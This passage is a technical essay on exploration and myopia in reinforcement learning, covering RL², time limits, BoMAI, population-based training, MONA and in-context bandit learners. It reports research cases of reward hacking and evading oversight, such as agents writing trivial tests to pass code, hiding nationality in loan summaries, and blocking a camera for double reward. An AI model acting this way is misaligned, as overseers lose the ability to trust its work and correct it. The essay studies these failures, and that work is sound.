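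Their bandit experiments make the difference easy to see, because every play was an episode of its own. An agent that counted only the present episode would be greedy. With ten arms whose success rates came from a uniform distribution, the average total rewards were:

| Episodes per trial | Greedy | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 77.1 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 500 | 395.0 | 437.8 | 432.5 |

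With only ten episodes, an agent has little time to use what it learns, and the methods perform about equally well. Over longer trials, RL² clearly beats the greedy strategy. Total reward measures exploration only indirectly, but it is fairly good evidence here because the greedy strategy picks the arm with the highest posterior mean in every round. Apart from luck in breaking ties, a policy can only beat it by sometimes playing an arm that looks worse.

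The maze experiments are less conclusive about the premium. The agent had two episodes to find a target in the same maze. In small mazes, its successful routes averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, and the second route was no longer than the first in 91.7% of mazes. That share fell to 71.4% in mazes larger than those it had trained on. Sometimes the agent forgot where the target was and searched again. These results, which come from the best training run, show that information crossed the reset, but not that the agent gave anything up to get it, because searching for the target also earned reward in the first episode.

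Training on an objective that spans several episodes does not always produce a policy that explores well. *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Stadie, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested RL² in Krazy World, a grid world where the effects of coloured tiles change from task to task. The agent kept finding one goal square and then stopped exploring.

Their remedy, E-RL², designates some episodes as exploratory. The network still receives the rewards from those episodes as input, but training counts them as zero, so an action there gets credit only for reward in later episodes. This is the reverse of a one-episode myopic objective. In the earlier two-round game with a known arm at 0.6, information was worth 0.033 and getting it meant giving up 0.1, so the agent took the known arm. If the first round's reward did not count, the agent would start on the uncertain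 arm, since any positive value of information would justify that choice.

E-RL² had the best final score in Krazy World, while plain RL² did comparatively badly and varied widely between runs. In a set of mazes, both did better than the methods without recurrent memory.

### Value estimates that reach past a time limit

Rewards can also cross a reset through the training algorithm, with no change to the agent's memory. Many reinforcement learning methods keep an estimate V(s) of the future reward available from each state s. After a step that yields reward r and leads to state s′, they bootstrap, which means they move V(s) towards a target built from r and the estimate V(s′). Whether rewards cross the reset depends on how the method treats the last step of an episode.

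Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tasks that really end at a certain time from tasks that a designer cuts short for convenience, usually to give the agent more varied experience. For tasks cut short, they recommend the target

$$y=\begin{cases} r & \text{if the task itself has ended}\\ r+\gamma V(s') & \text{otherwise, including at a time limit}\end{cases}$$

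The second line adds the estimated value of carrying on as though the reset had not happened.

They tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. An agent trained with this target on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. When they treated the time limit as a real ending and told the agent how much time remained, it learned to leap forward just before the end and fall, because nothing after the limit counted. The two agents had similar resets but very different horizons, so an observer could not have inferred an agent's horizon from the length of its training episodes alone.

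Bootstrapping past a time limit makes later decisions count again, but it doesn't give the agent memory. V(s′) can include the value of information about an uncertain arm only if the agent's state includes what it has learned about that arm, for example through a record of past payoffs. With γ = 0.9, the uniform-prior arm has an index of 0.5 in a truly final round. If training treats the end as only a time limit and the value estimates are accurate, the index is 0.703, the same as for unlimited play.

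Accuracy is hard to achieve in that case because the agent never plays a round beyond the limit, so it has to estimate the value of a long record of payoffs from experience with shorter ones. The continuation it values is also imaginary. Pardo and colleagues note that their agent never experiences a transition from the last state of one episode to the first state of the next. A penalty that arrives only in the real next episode would therefore not enter its estimates.

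An agent can also mistakenly count reward that it cannot reach before the episode ends. Pardo and colleagues trained an agent in a grid with goals worth 50 and 20, where each move gives a reward of −1 and an episode lasts three steps. The training algorithm treated the time limit as a real ending, but the agent could not observe how much time remained, so its value estimate for each cell averaged over occasions when it had time to reach a goal and occasions when it did not. By their formula, a cell four moves from the larger goal, and no closer to the smaller one, has an estimated value of about 12. The true value is 0, since the agent cannot reach either goal in time and its best choice is to stay put. The trained agent headed for the nearest goal even when it had too little time to get there.

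Similarly, an agent that can't tell how many rounds remain may keep a premium in its last round. Pardo and colleagues point out that methods such as REINFORCE, which credit actions with the full reward an episode actually produced, don't have this leak. But these methods can still learn a poor policy if the best action depends on the time remaining and the agent can't observe it.

### Notes and files

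Some chat assistants save notes about a user and read them in later conversations, and coding agents often leave files in the projects they work on. If an episode is one conversation or one task, these notes and files cross the reset even though the model starts afresh.

Notes restore memory, but they are useful only if what they describe persists, such as a user's preferences or the behaviour of a piece of software. Notes alone don't make later decisions count toward the assistant's current objective. An assistant whose objective covers one conversation is like the agents that share data but not rewards. It can use what earlier conversations recorded, but it gains nothing by leaving better information for later ones. If training also credited an action in one conversation with reward from later ones, the notes would serve the same function as the hidden state in RL², and the assistant would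 have a reason to experiment in one conversation to improve later ones.

A note's effect also depends on whether it records data, such as that an option failed twice, or gives an instruction, such as to try another option next time. An assistant that follows instructions may carry out the instruction without placing any value on the information it would gain. A series of conversations could then look like a long-term experiment even though no conversation had an objective that extended beyond it. Wiping the notes would prevent this, but it would also discard information that episode-bound agents can safely use.

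### A boxed agent with separate exploration

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent designed around the reset, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI). It is a theoretical algorithm that requires far too much computation to run. BoMAI operates in a sealed room with a human operator and chooses its actions to maximise reward in the present episode. Opening the door ends the episode, so the agent's rewards for that episode are settled before it could affect the outside world, and it has no use for power there.

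Information still crosses the reset, since BoMAI updates its beliefs on everything it has seen in every episode. Cohen and colleagues also worried that the agent might come to believe its reward is whatever number the computer ends up storing, which someone could alter after the door opens. The agent would then consider events after the episode when planning, which the designers had meant to prevent. To discourage such beliefs, the prior penalises models of the world that need more memory to simulate an episode, on the assumption that modelling the outside world as well as the room takes extra memory. Cohen and colleagues show that with a severe enough penalty, the agent probably ends up with a harmless model.

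When BoMAI is not exploring, it plans with only the most probable model of the world, which changes how it values uncertain options even within an episode. Suppose an unknown machine either always gives a reward of 1 or always gives 0, and the agent assigns a probability of 0.4 to the first possibility. A known machine gives 0.5, and ten rounds remain. An agent that used its full beliefs would try the unknown machine and switch to the known one if it got 0, for an expected total of 6.7, compared with 5 from using the known machine throughout. An agent that plans with only the most probable model expects no reward from the unknown machine and never tries it.

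The error can also go the other way. If the probability is 0.6, the agent treats the machine as certain to pay. With one round left, it would prefer this machine to a known payment of 0.9, although the posterior mean is only 0.6. By definition that is a premium of 0.4, but it comes from ignoring uncertainty and has nothing to do with learning. (A single model of the world can itself contain hidden facts for the agent to discover, so BoMAI may still gather some information for use within an episode.)

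An agent like this could easily get stuck, so Cohen and colleagues added exploration from outside its objective. Before each episode the algorithm calculates the expected information gain, IG, which measures how much the agent's beliefs would change on average if a human mentor chose all the actions. It then hands the whole episode to the mentor with probability

$$p=\min\{1,\ \eta\cdot\mathrm{IG}\}$$

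where η is a constant that the designer sets. The agent does not choose to explore and gives up no reward by its own decision.

This exploration fades as the agent learns. The agent hands an episode to the mentor with probability p, and the expected information gain from a mentor episode is at least p/η, so each episode yields an expected gain of at least p²/η. The agent starts with finite uncertainty, so the total gain is finite, and the sum of p² over all episodes must be finite too. Roughly, p falls faster than 1/√i, where i is the episode number. For example, a probability of 1/i would satisfy this condition and give about 14 expected mentor episodes in the first million.

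The mentor's episodes also support the guarantee that BoMAI eventually collects at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would, provided that its initial hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's policy. Episode-bound agents without a mentor have no such guarantee. But the guarantee only requires BoMAI to do as well as the mentor, and an option the mentor never tries can stay untested forever, however good it is.

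## Myopic training and the longer-horizon processes around it

BoMAI's designers put exploration outside the agent's objective on purpose. Exploration can also end up outside a myopic learner's objective without anyone planning it, because the learner is usually part of a larger process that counts later results, such as a search for good settings or a long training run.

### From myopic training to myopic cognition

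*Open Problems with Myopia* describes a button that gives an agent +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. Myopic training would reinforce pressing it, because it credits the press only with the +1.

But if no such button appears during training, and nothing an agent does in one episode affects the next, an agent that cares only about the present episode would choose the same actions and receive the same updates as one that cares about every episode. Their behavior would differ only once they encountered the button.

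An agent that cares only about the present episode might still not press the button. Suppose the agents in successive episodes all reason alike. If they all press, each gets +1 from its own press and −10 from its predecessor's, for a total of −9, whereas each gets 0 if none of them press. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence of what its predecessor chose will prefer not to press, even though it can't change that earlier choice. An agent may also decide not to press because it is unsure when it is acting. In a variant of the example, a press gives +1 now and −10 to every agent after timestep 1,000. If the agent thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is one of those later agents, the expected penalty is larger than the reward.

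Many people expect myopia by default. One argument in the comments on *Non-myopia stories* is that a model has no reason to care about what happens after an episode if training never rewards it for that. The essay itself suggests that myopia may not be the default, because training may favour simple goals and a goal without an end date is simpler. For example, "maximise stamps indefinitely" is shorter than "maximise stamps up until 11:59 pm today".

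Which side is right probably depends on whether long-term concern would have lowered the reward within an episode during training. If so, the updates discourage it. Otherwise, the updates don't affect it, and the result depends on which goals the training procedure tends to produce. Exploration for the sake of later episodes usually does lower the reward within an episode, since the agent has to take an option that looks worse now. The default expectation is therefore better supported for exploration than for long-term goals that never affect behaviour in training.

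A myopic model can still think about the future. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* points out that a language model predicting a chess move may have to work out how the opponent will respond several moves later. The essay calls an agent "value-myopic" if it places no value on future states or rewards. Such an agent can plan ahead in this way and still have no uncertainty premium.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

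Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learning algorithms that look myopic on paper also behave myopically. In their main test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its opponent is its own previous choice. The rewards are:

| | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
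| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current round's reward by 1/2 and raises the next round's by 1, whatever the agent does in that next round. An agent should therefore always cooperate if its discount factor γ is above 1/2 and always defect if it is below. Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0 and counted an algorithm as failing if it learned to cooperate more often than it defected.

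The agent observes nothing before it chooses, and its policy is one number, the probability of defecting. With γ = 0, REINFORCE credits each choice only with the reward from the same round. The previous choice raises or lowers the reward for both actions equally, so defecting always earns 1/2 more than cooperating, and the updates push up the probability of defecting. REINFORCE passed the test, with almost no sign of the incentive to cooperate.

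Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, population-based training (PBT), which trains many learners in parallel. After every T steps, PBT ranks the learners by performance, measured here as reward in the last step of the interval, and replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. It also randomly adjusts each learner's settings, in this case only the learning rate. The inner learners were otherwise unchanged, with γ still at 0.

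With PBT and a large population, the agents often failed. They failed more often when the population was larger or the interval was shorter. Krueger and colleagues had expected both effects, because a larger population is more likely to contain a few learners that happen to cooperate a lot, and a shorter interval gives PBT more opportunities to copy them.

PBT favours cooperation even though it evaluates learners over only one step, because a learner's reward depends on its previous choice, which came from nearly the same policy. A learner that always cooperates scores 0, and one that always defects scores −1/2. Any learner could gain 1/2 by switching to defection, but only for one round.

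An appendix to the paper illustrates this with five agents that don't learn, a one-step interval and a population that starts out cooperating. If one agent switches to defecting, it scores 1/2, and PBT copies it over one of the cooperators. In the next round the original defector scores −1/2, while the copy scores 1/2 because the agent it replaced had cooperated. If we continue the example, both defectors soon score −1/2 while the remaining cooperators score 0. PBT then replaces the defectors one at a time, and from the sixth round all five agents cooperate again.

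An outer loop can also favour cooperation by adding up reward over several steps. To isolate this effect, Krueger and colleagues replaced PBT with a second copy of REINFORCE that adjusted the policy to increase total reward over the last T steps. Cooperation then appeared only when T was greater than 1. Within those T steps, an agent that always cooperates loses T/2 in reward and gains T − 1, because the benefit of the last choice arrives after the interval ends. The net change is a loss of 1/2 for one step, zero for two and a gain of 4 for ten.

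They found the same pattern in supervised learning, where a system learns to predict given answers. Their learner predicted two random quantities, each with an average of 0, and its loss was the squared error. If it predicted above 0.5 for one quantity, the other had no variance in the next round. Predicting just over 0.5 instead of 0 adds about 0.25 to the expected loss now and removes the other quantity's variance from the next loss. Learners trained in the ordinary way did not exploit this, but those trained with PBT often did.

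### Cooperation without an outer loop

Q-learning, another common algorithm, sometimes failed the test with γ = 0 and no outer loop. It estimates each action's value and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. In this experiment, the estimate was the average reward the action had earned so far, and the agent chose at random 10% of the time.

If the agent had cooperated in the previous round half the time, regardless of its present choice, defecting would earn an average reward of 0 and cooperating −1/2. But an agent that mostly repeats itself usually cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defects after defecting, for −1/2. Cooperating can then look as good as defecting, because the averages combine the effect of the present choice with the effect of the previous one.

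In three of the first five runs, the agent cooperated about 80–90% of the time. In these failed runs, its estimates for cooperating and defecting both stayed near −0.07. This pattern can last because an occasional defection after repeated cooperation earns 1/2, which raises the estimate for defecting. The agent then defects repeatedly, gets −1/2 each time, and returns to cooperating once that estimate has fallen far enough. The failures persisted when Krueger and colleagues extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000.

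However, the result needed a special starting point. Each agent began with one invented memory of defecting after a defection, and with its choice before the first round set to "cooperate". With this start, 10 of 30 agents mostly cooperated, whereas every agent learned to defect without it.

A commenter on *Non-myopia stories* argued that nobody had shown non-myopia without meta-learning, meaning an outer loop such as PBT. Another commenter corrected this by pointing out the Q-learning result, which the essay now mentions. However, the Q-learner misjudges the effect of its own choice in the current round rather than valuing the next round. An agent that estimated this effect correctly would defect.

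### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping to stop outer loops from rewarding investment in later rounds. They run as many copies of the environment as there are learners and move every learner to the next copy after each step. A learner that cooperates still loses 1/2, but the benefit of 1 goes to the next learner to enter that copy.

Suppose a share c of the learners always cooperate and the rest always defect. With swapping, each learner enters a copy of the environment where the previous action was cooperation with probability c, whatever its own policy. Cooperators then receive an average reward of c − 1 and defectors c − 1/2, so PBT now favours defectors. This requires that the copies do not affect each other and that there are more learners than steps in a PBT interval, so that no learner returns to a copy before PBT ranks the population.

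Swapping brought cooperation close to its level without an outer loop in both the prisoner's dilemma and the prediction task. It also stopped Q-learning from producing agents that mostly cooperated. But with ten learners and a one-step interval, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

It also did little in a more realistic simulation of a news recommender, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Seeing an article raised a user's interest in its topic, and users shown topics they liked became more likely to return. A recommender could therefore become more accurate by predicting better or by making its audience easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues trained 20 recommenders with and without PBT, ranking them by accuracy every ten steps.

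PBT made the recommenders more accurate sooner, but it also made the audience and its interests change faster, and the interests changed more overall. PBT was associated with more change than ordinary training only among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, and with less change below that. Swapping did not noticeably reduce the change under PBT, and without PBT it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues think swapping is unsuitable here because the simulated audiences become different from one another, so a recommender that has adapted to one audience may be wrong for the next.

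These 2020 experiments used very small systems. They show that an outer loop can override a myopic learner even when the learner's reward and discount factor stay the same, but not how often this happens in large models, which developers rarely train by copying the best of a thousand versions every few steps. A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* expects policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE to encourage reward-seeking agents to defect in such dilemmas, and expects some cooperation only if training selects among whole policies.

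Developers make some selections of that kind when they compare training runs and keep the best settings. *Non-myopia stories* describes this as a weak outer loop and leaves open whether it is strong enough to produce non-myopia. Picking the best of 16 runs gives at most four bits of information, far less than population-based training (PBT) provides over a long run.

### When an outer loop would favour exploration

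The prisoner's dilemma measures willingness to invest in later reward. Cooperating gives the agent no information, and the agent has nothing to learn that would improve a later choice. Applying the result to exploration is therefore an inference that needs additional assumptions.

Suppose that in the ten-round slot machine game the known machine pays 0.6 a round, and each learner has its own unknown machine that is equally likely to pay 1 every round or nothing. Greedy learners stay with the known machine and total 6. Explorers try the unknown machine first and total either 10 or 5.4, which averages 7.7. An outer loop that adjusts learners to raise their average total would therefore favour exploration, even if each learner's own training credited only immediate reward.

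The explorers must also remember what they found. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), for instance, a language model keeps the transcript of earlier episodes when the environment resets.

How the outer loop scores the learners also matters. PBT compares ranks, so it ignores the size of a gain or loss. Suppose it ranks 100 learners, half of them explorers, by their ten-round totals. About 25 explorers finish at the top with 10, and about 25 finish at the bottom with 5.4. PBT replaces 20 of the unlucky explorers with copies of 20 lucky ones, so the number of explorers stays the same.

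If PBT scores learners only on the last round, as it did in the experiments, the lucky explorers score 1 and everybody else scores 0.6. The top 20 are still all explorers, but the bottom 20 are now a random draw from the other 75 learners, of whom about 50 are greedy. On average, one round of copying therefore raises the number of explorers from 50 to about 63. Scoring only final performance ignores what a learner gave up earlier, so a developer who selects models by final results may favour exploration without intending to.

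The benefit of exploring also has to stay with the learner that explored. Suppose everyone played the same unknown machine and could see everyone else's results. A greedy learner would collect 0.6 in the first round, while an explorer would collect 0.5 on average, and from then on both would use whichever machine was better. The greedy learner would average 7.8 in total and the explorer 7.7. Sharing data therefore affects exploration the way context swapping affects cooperation, because others can use the benefit without giving up any reward to produce it.

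Even if all these conditions hold, the outer loop has to act faster than the inner training, which penalises every exploratory choice that looks worse at the time.

### Optimism in preference training

Exploration can also benefit a training run when it doesn't benefit the model being trained. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers often use to train language models, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the developer trains the language model to score well under the reward model. An episode is typically one response, so the language model has no later decision that could benefit from what the comparison reveals.

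However, the four requirements for a premium can all hold over the whole training run. Later rounds matter to the developer, the data set keeps every comparison, people's preferences stay reasonably stable, and nobody learns how people would judge a response the model never gives. In online RLHF, which collects new comparisons during training, the model's responses determine what the developer learns.

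Developers usually leave this exploration to the model's own randomness. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) notes that a model may never produce the best response if it gives that response a small probability. For example, if the probability stays at 1 in 1,000 and the developer samples two responses to the same prompt in each of 100 rounds, the best response has only an 18% chance of ever appearing.

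Some recent algorithms explore deliberately by adding a bonus to the estimated reward of uncertain responses. The algorithm in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) works as follows in each round:

1. It draws one response from the current policy and one from the previous round's policy.
2. It obtains a preference between the two.
3. It refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far.
4. It adds a bonus for uncertainty to the estimated reward.
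5. It makes the next policy the best one for this optimistic estimate, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model.

With the most common form of that penalty, the best policy gives a response y a probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r(y)+b(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where π_ref is the reference model, r̂ is the estimated reward, b is the bonus and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability, their estimated rewards are 1.0 and 0.8, and β is 0.25. Without a bonus, the policy picks the second response 31% of the time. If that response is uncertain enough to earn a bonus of 0.5, the figure rises to 77%.

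The comparisons reveal only differences in reward. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that people prefer response y to response y′ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

so its bonus depends on uncertainty about the gap between the two rewards. If the developer is unsure how good both responses are but knows they are equally good, comparing them teaches nothing.

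The language model doesn't need to value information for this to happen. If we treat the optimistic score as its reward, it is greedy. If we compare its choices with the reward model's plain estimates, it accepts lower estimated reward for more uncertain responses. This premium is useful to the training run, which can use the resulting comparisons in later rounds. But if the developer stops training and releases a policy fitted to the optimistic scores, that policy still leans towards responses whose reward estimates were uncertain, although no later round will use the results. A last round of training without the bonus would reduce this tendency.

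### One-step training with an overseer's foresight

*MONA*, the Google DeepMind proposal whose name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, deliberately puts long-term considerations into a one-step reward. In each state s, the agent learns to choose the action a that maximises

$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)$$

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Because later rewards don't count, the agent has no reason from its training to prepare a trick that pays off at a later step, unless the overseer approves of the preparation. It does have a reason to mislead the overseer about the present action.

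The DeepMind team compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings where an agent could get more reward by cheating over two or more steps. They gave both methods the same rewards.

In one setting, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on their correctness but not their thoroughness. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and then poor code that passed them. The MONA model earned less reward during training but did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

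In another experiment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten text to decide on the loan. The team built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. The ordinary model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, describing the same finances more negatively for some applicants. When the team changed only the stated nationality, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed.

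The last setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent that optimised over enough steps learned to block the camera with one box and then push both in for double reward. An agent with a one-step horizon and accurate approval pushed in a single box. When the team added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well.

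The team did not measure whether agents gathered information. But according to a theorem in an appendix to the paper, one-step training produces a policy that is optimal over the whole task if the approval for an action equals the expected value of the next state under the best possible policy. When the state includes what the agent has learned, that expected value includes the value of information.

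In the two-round bandit with a known arm at 0.55 and a uniform prior on the other arm, a greedy agent takes the known arm. Ideal approval adds the expected reward from the next round, which is 0.55 after the known arm and 0.608 after the uncertain one. The totals are 1.100 and 1.108, so an agent trained with γ = 0 on these rewards should start on the uncertain arm. The 0.058 difference in expected next-round reward is the value of information, D, for this choice.

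The overseer therefore decides how much exploration to reward. An overseer who wants a coding agent to run the existing tests before changing a program can approve of that step without knowing the results. An overseer who dislikes untested options can withhold approval from them. How much the agent explores depends on the overseer's estimates, so it will explore too much if the overseer overestimates how much information a trial would provide.

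But the approval must come before the result. In the loan task, the team also tried basing approval on the result when a fixed copy of the model finished the task. The agent learned to signal nationality to that copy, and the cheating returned. An overseer who rewards useful discoveries after seeing them would create a similar problem, because the reward would depend on the outcome rather than on whether the step seemed sensible beforehand.

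*MONA* ranks ways of constructing approval from safest to least safe. The safest bases approval on the overseer's prediction of how they would complete the task themselves. The least safe carries out the whole task and passes back the actual rewards, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

One-step training also doesn't guarantee myopic cognition. The paper says that MONA removes only the reinforcement learning incentive for long-term tricks, and that a model might still pursue them because of a character it acquired elsewhere. Approval can also teach long-term thinking directly. *Non-myopia stories* imagines an AI that adds features to a program, which a human scores by guessing how many users each feature will attract. The AI could learn to forecast user numbers itself and choose the features it expects to attract the most users. Myopic training would then have produced an agent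 that plans for effects long after the episode.

A longer horizon does not always lead to more reward. The paper gives an example in which a one-step agent gets the highest possible total, 91, and a two-step agent gets −91. The action that looks best immediately happens to be best in the long run too, while the action that looks best over two steps is not.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked the published data for a version of that task trained with a neural network. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The agent with ideal approval never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9%. The check confirmed the reported figures, but Heath did not repeat the original training at full length.

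Heath then replaced ideal approval with a learned version, built from one classifier that predicts intended behaviour and another that predicts cheating. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. He trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most configurations only once. He warns that the agent may have avoided cheating only because it lacked skill, since an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat.

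## Learned policies that explore although only immediate reward was trained

An overseer can give a one-step learner a reason to explore by approving of informative actions. Some networks seem to explore even when their training includes no such approval, no outer loop and no credit for later reward. This is puzzling, because such training should produce a greedy agent.

### What training on immediate reward should produce

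Suppose a network reads the history h of plays and payoffs in a bandit and outputs a number q for each arm. Training runs through many different bandits and adjusts the network to shrink the squared difference between q and the payoff r that followed. For a given history and arm a, the average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q-r)^2\mid h,a\big]=(q-\nu)^2+\mathrm{Var}(r\mid h,a),\qquad \nu=\mathbb{E}[r\mid h,a]$$

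The variance does not depend on q, so the loss is lowest when q equals ν, the arm's posterior mean with the training bandits as the prior. An agent that takes the arm with the highest output is therefore greedy. It has memory and learns, although its training does not reward learning.

The derivation assumes that the plays in the training data depended only on the recorded history. If an expert who already knew which arms were good had chosen the plays, the choice of an arm would be evidence that it was good.

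A greedy agent can appear to explore. Suppose a bandit has two arms whose success rates could equally be anything from 0 to 1. After one failure on the first arm, the network should output 1/3 for it and 1/2 for the untried arm, so the agent switches. After a success it should output 2/3 for the first arm, so the agent stays. The agent tries something new whenever its current arm does poorly, but it often settles too soon. With unlimited play, it never tries the second arm in 31% of such bandits, and in almost a fifth of those the second arm is the better one.

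In *Pretraining Decision Transformers with Reward Prediction for In-Context Multi-task Structured Bandit Learning*, Mukherjee, Hanna and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) in this way. They call the resulting policy greedy and warn that it may explore too little, so they added a version that picks each arm with probability proportional to exp(r̂/τ), where r̂ is the arm's predicted reward and τ is 0.05. If two arms have predicted rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, this version picks the second arm 12% of the time, however often the agent has already tried it.

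The greedy version still had lower regret than other methods in the main tests by Mukherjee and colleagues. The arms in those tests shared a hidden structure, so a greedy agent could use payoffs from some arms to learn about others without playing them. They describe the model's behaviour as "implicit two-phase exploration", which shows how easily greedy choices can be called exploration.

### A language model with no credit for later episodes

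Rentschler and Roberts tested the greedy prediction almost directly. Each episode of their bandit task is a single play. The fine-tuned Llama model reads the recent actions and payoffs in its context and outputs a value for each arm, and the agent takes the arm with the highest value.

They trained the model with deep Q-learning, which moves the value of an action towards the target

$$y=r+\gamma_{\text{episode}}\,\max_{a'}Q(h',a')$$

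where h′ is the history including the new payoff. In the main runs the between-episode discount γ_episode was 0.9, so the second term could include the value of information. When it is 0, the target is just r, and the model should learn posterior means.

The model's score collapsed when payoff rates did not persist or the model had too little memory, as the theory predicts for any learner, greedy or not. But setting the between-episode discount to zero did not appreciably lower the score in the bandit task.

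The discount did matter in the second task, a version of the game Frozen Lake. An agent has to cross a small grid to a goal without falling into a hole, and it earns 1/t if it arrives after t steps. The model scored 0.670 with a non-zero between-episode discount and 0.408 with a discount of zero, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap.

An agent with a between-episode discount of zero still values reward from later steps in the same episode, so it has a reason to look for the goal, and it can use what it remembers from earlier attempts. It has no reason to spend extra steps now to find a shorter route for next time, so the theory would predict a lower score. Even with credit for later episodes, some agents reached the goal early by chance and then stopped exploring, much as Stadie and colleagues had seen with RL².

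### The pseudo-Thompson-sampling hypothesis

Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the bandit result arises because the model outputs something like a random draw from the rewards that are plausible given its context, rather than the mean reward. Choosing the action with the highest output would then resemble Thompson sampling. A transformer's calculation is deterministic, but they cite work suggesting that its outputs can vary almost randomly with irrelevant details of a long context. They call the proposed effect pseudo-Thompson sampling.

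Thompson sampling draws a possible value of an arm's mean, not a possible payoff. The hypothesis depends on this distinction, but their description leaves it out. Suppose the agent knows for certain that two arms succeed 90% and 50% of the time. Thompson sampling always picks the first. An agent that drew a payoff of 1 or 0 for each arm, took the higher and broke ties at random would pick the worse arm 30% of the time, however much it learned. So for the hypothesis to hold, the model's outputs would have to vary with its uncertainty about the mean, and vary less as that uncertainty shrinks.

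Training also discourages such variation. For an untried arm with a uniform prior, a network that outputs 1/2 has an average squared error of 0.25. A network that outputs a random draw from the posterior adds the posterior variance of 1/12, for an error of 0.33. The extra error falls to about 0.01 after ten successes and ten failures. Pseudo-Thompson sampling would therefore have to be a mistake that training fails to correct, and that is largest for the least-tried arms, where it adds the most squared error. An imperfectly trained network could still make this mistake.

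The main evidence for the hypothesis is the entropy of the model's choices, which measures how evenly they are spread over the arms. Rentschler and Roberts ran many trials on the same bandit, each starting with different randomly generated episodes in the context. Choices varied widely between trials at first and became more alike as the model gained experience.

A greedy agent could produce the same pattern without sampling from a posterior. Before it has any relevant data, its estimates for the three arms are almost equal, so slight effects of the context can determine which is highest. Across trials, the first choice would look random, with an entropy of up to 1.58 bits. Once one arm has clearly done better, these effects no longer change the ranking, so the agent chooses the same arm in most trials and the entropy falls.

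The random episodes complicate the result further. If they came from the same bandit that the model then faced, the model started with data on every arm and had less need to explore. If they came from other bandits, they were the kind of irrelevant material that could break ties.

The training data add another source of error. They came from agents that chose among three arms uniformly at random, so the model did not learn from anyone's exploration strategy. But the chance that 20 random plays in a row all use the same arm is about one in 1.2 billion. An agent that has settled on an arm produces such histories, and the model's estimates may be poor there. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) describe this general problem in *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making* and address it by mixing histories generated by the model itself into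 the training data.

A good score does not show that the agent explored. In the RL² experiments, the greedy player's total over 100 plays works out at 0.66 on a scale from random to all-knowing play, compared with 0.80 for the Gittins index. Rentschler and Roberts's model beat Thompson sampling by 0.704 to 0.614 in the main run, but in a short game that may be a sign that the model explored less than Thompson sampling does. Wang and colleagues' transformer had lower regret than UCB and Thompson sampling over 100 rounds with 20 arms, which they attribute partly to its greedier choices.

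A better check would keep the informative plays fixed and change only the irrelevant ones. Suppose one arm is known to give 0.6, and the other has one success and one failure. Thompson sampling picks the second arm 35% of the time. If that arm instead has ten successes and ten failures, its posterior mean is still 0.5, but the rate falls to 17%. A greedy agent with accurate estimates always picks the first arm in both cases.

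Rentschler and Roberts say that nobody has established the mechanism theoretically and that it may not carry over to more complex tasks. Their bandit result shows that a model can keep a good score without credit for later episodes, but not that the model gives up reward in order to learn.

### Predicting the best action

Training can produce Thompson sampling much more directly. Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a model called the Decision-Pretrained Transformer. They generated many bandits, recorded some plays from each, and labelled each record with the arm that was truly best. They could do this because they had built the bandits and knew the answer. The model M then learned to predict the label a* from the record D, with loss

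$$-\log M(a^*\mid D)$$

Many different bandits can produce the same record, and the best arm is not the same in all of them. The loss is lowest when the model gives each arm the probability that it is the best one, given the record:

$$M(a\mid D)=P(a\text{ is best}\mid D)$$

Thompson sampling picks each arm with the probability that it is the best one, which is also the probability the model is trained to output. An agent that samples its action from the trained model is therefore doing Thompson sampling, although it never represents a hypothesis explicitly. For example, if two arms have uniform priors and the first has succeeded once, the first is better with probability 2/3. The model should then output 2/3 and 1/3, and the agent tries the second arm a third of the time.

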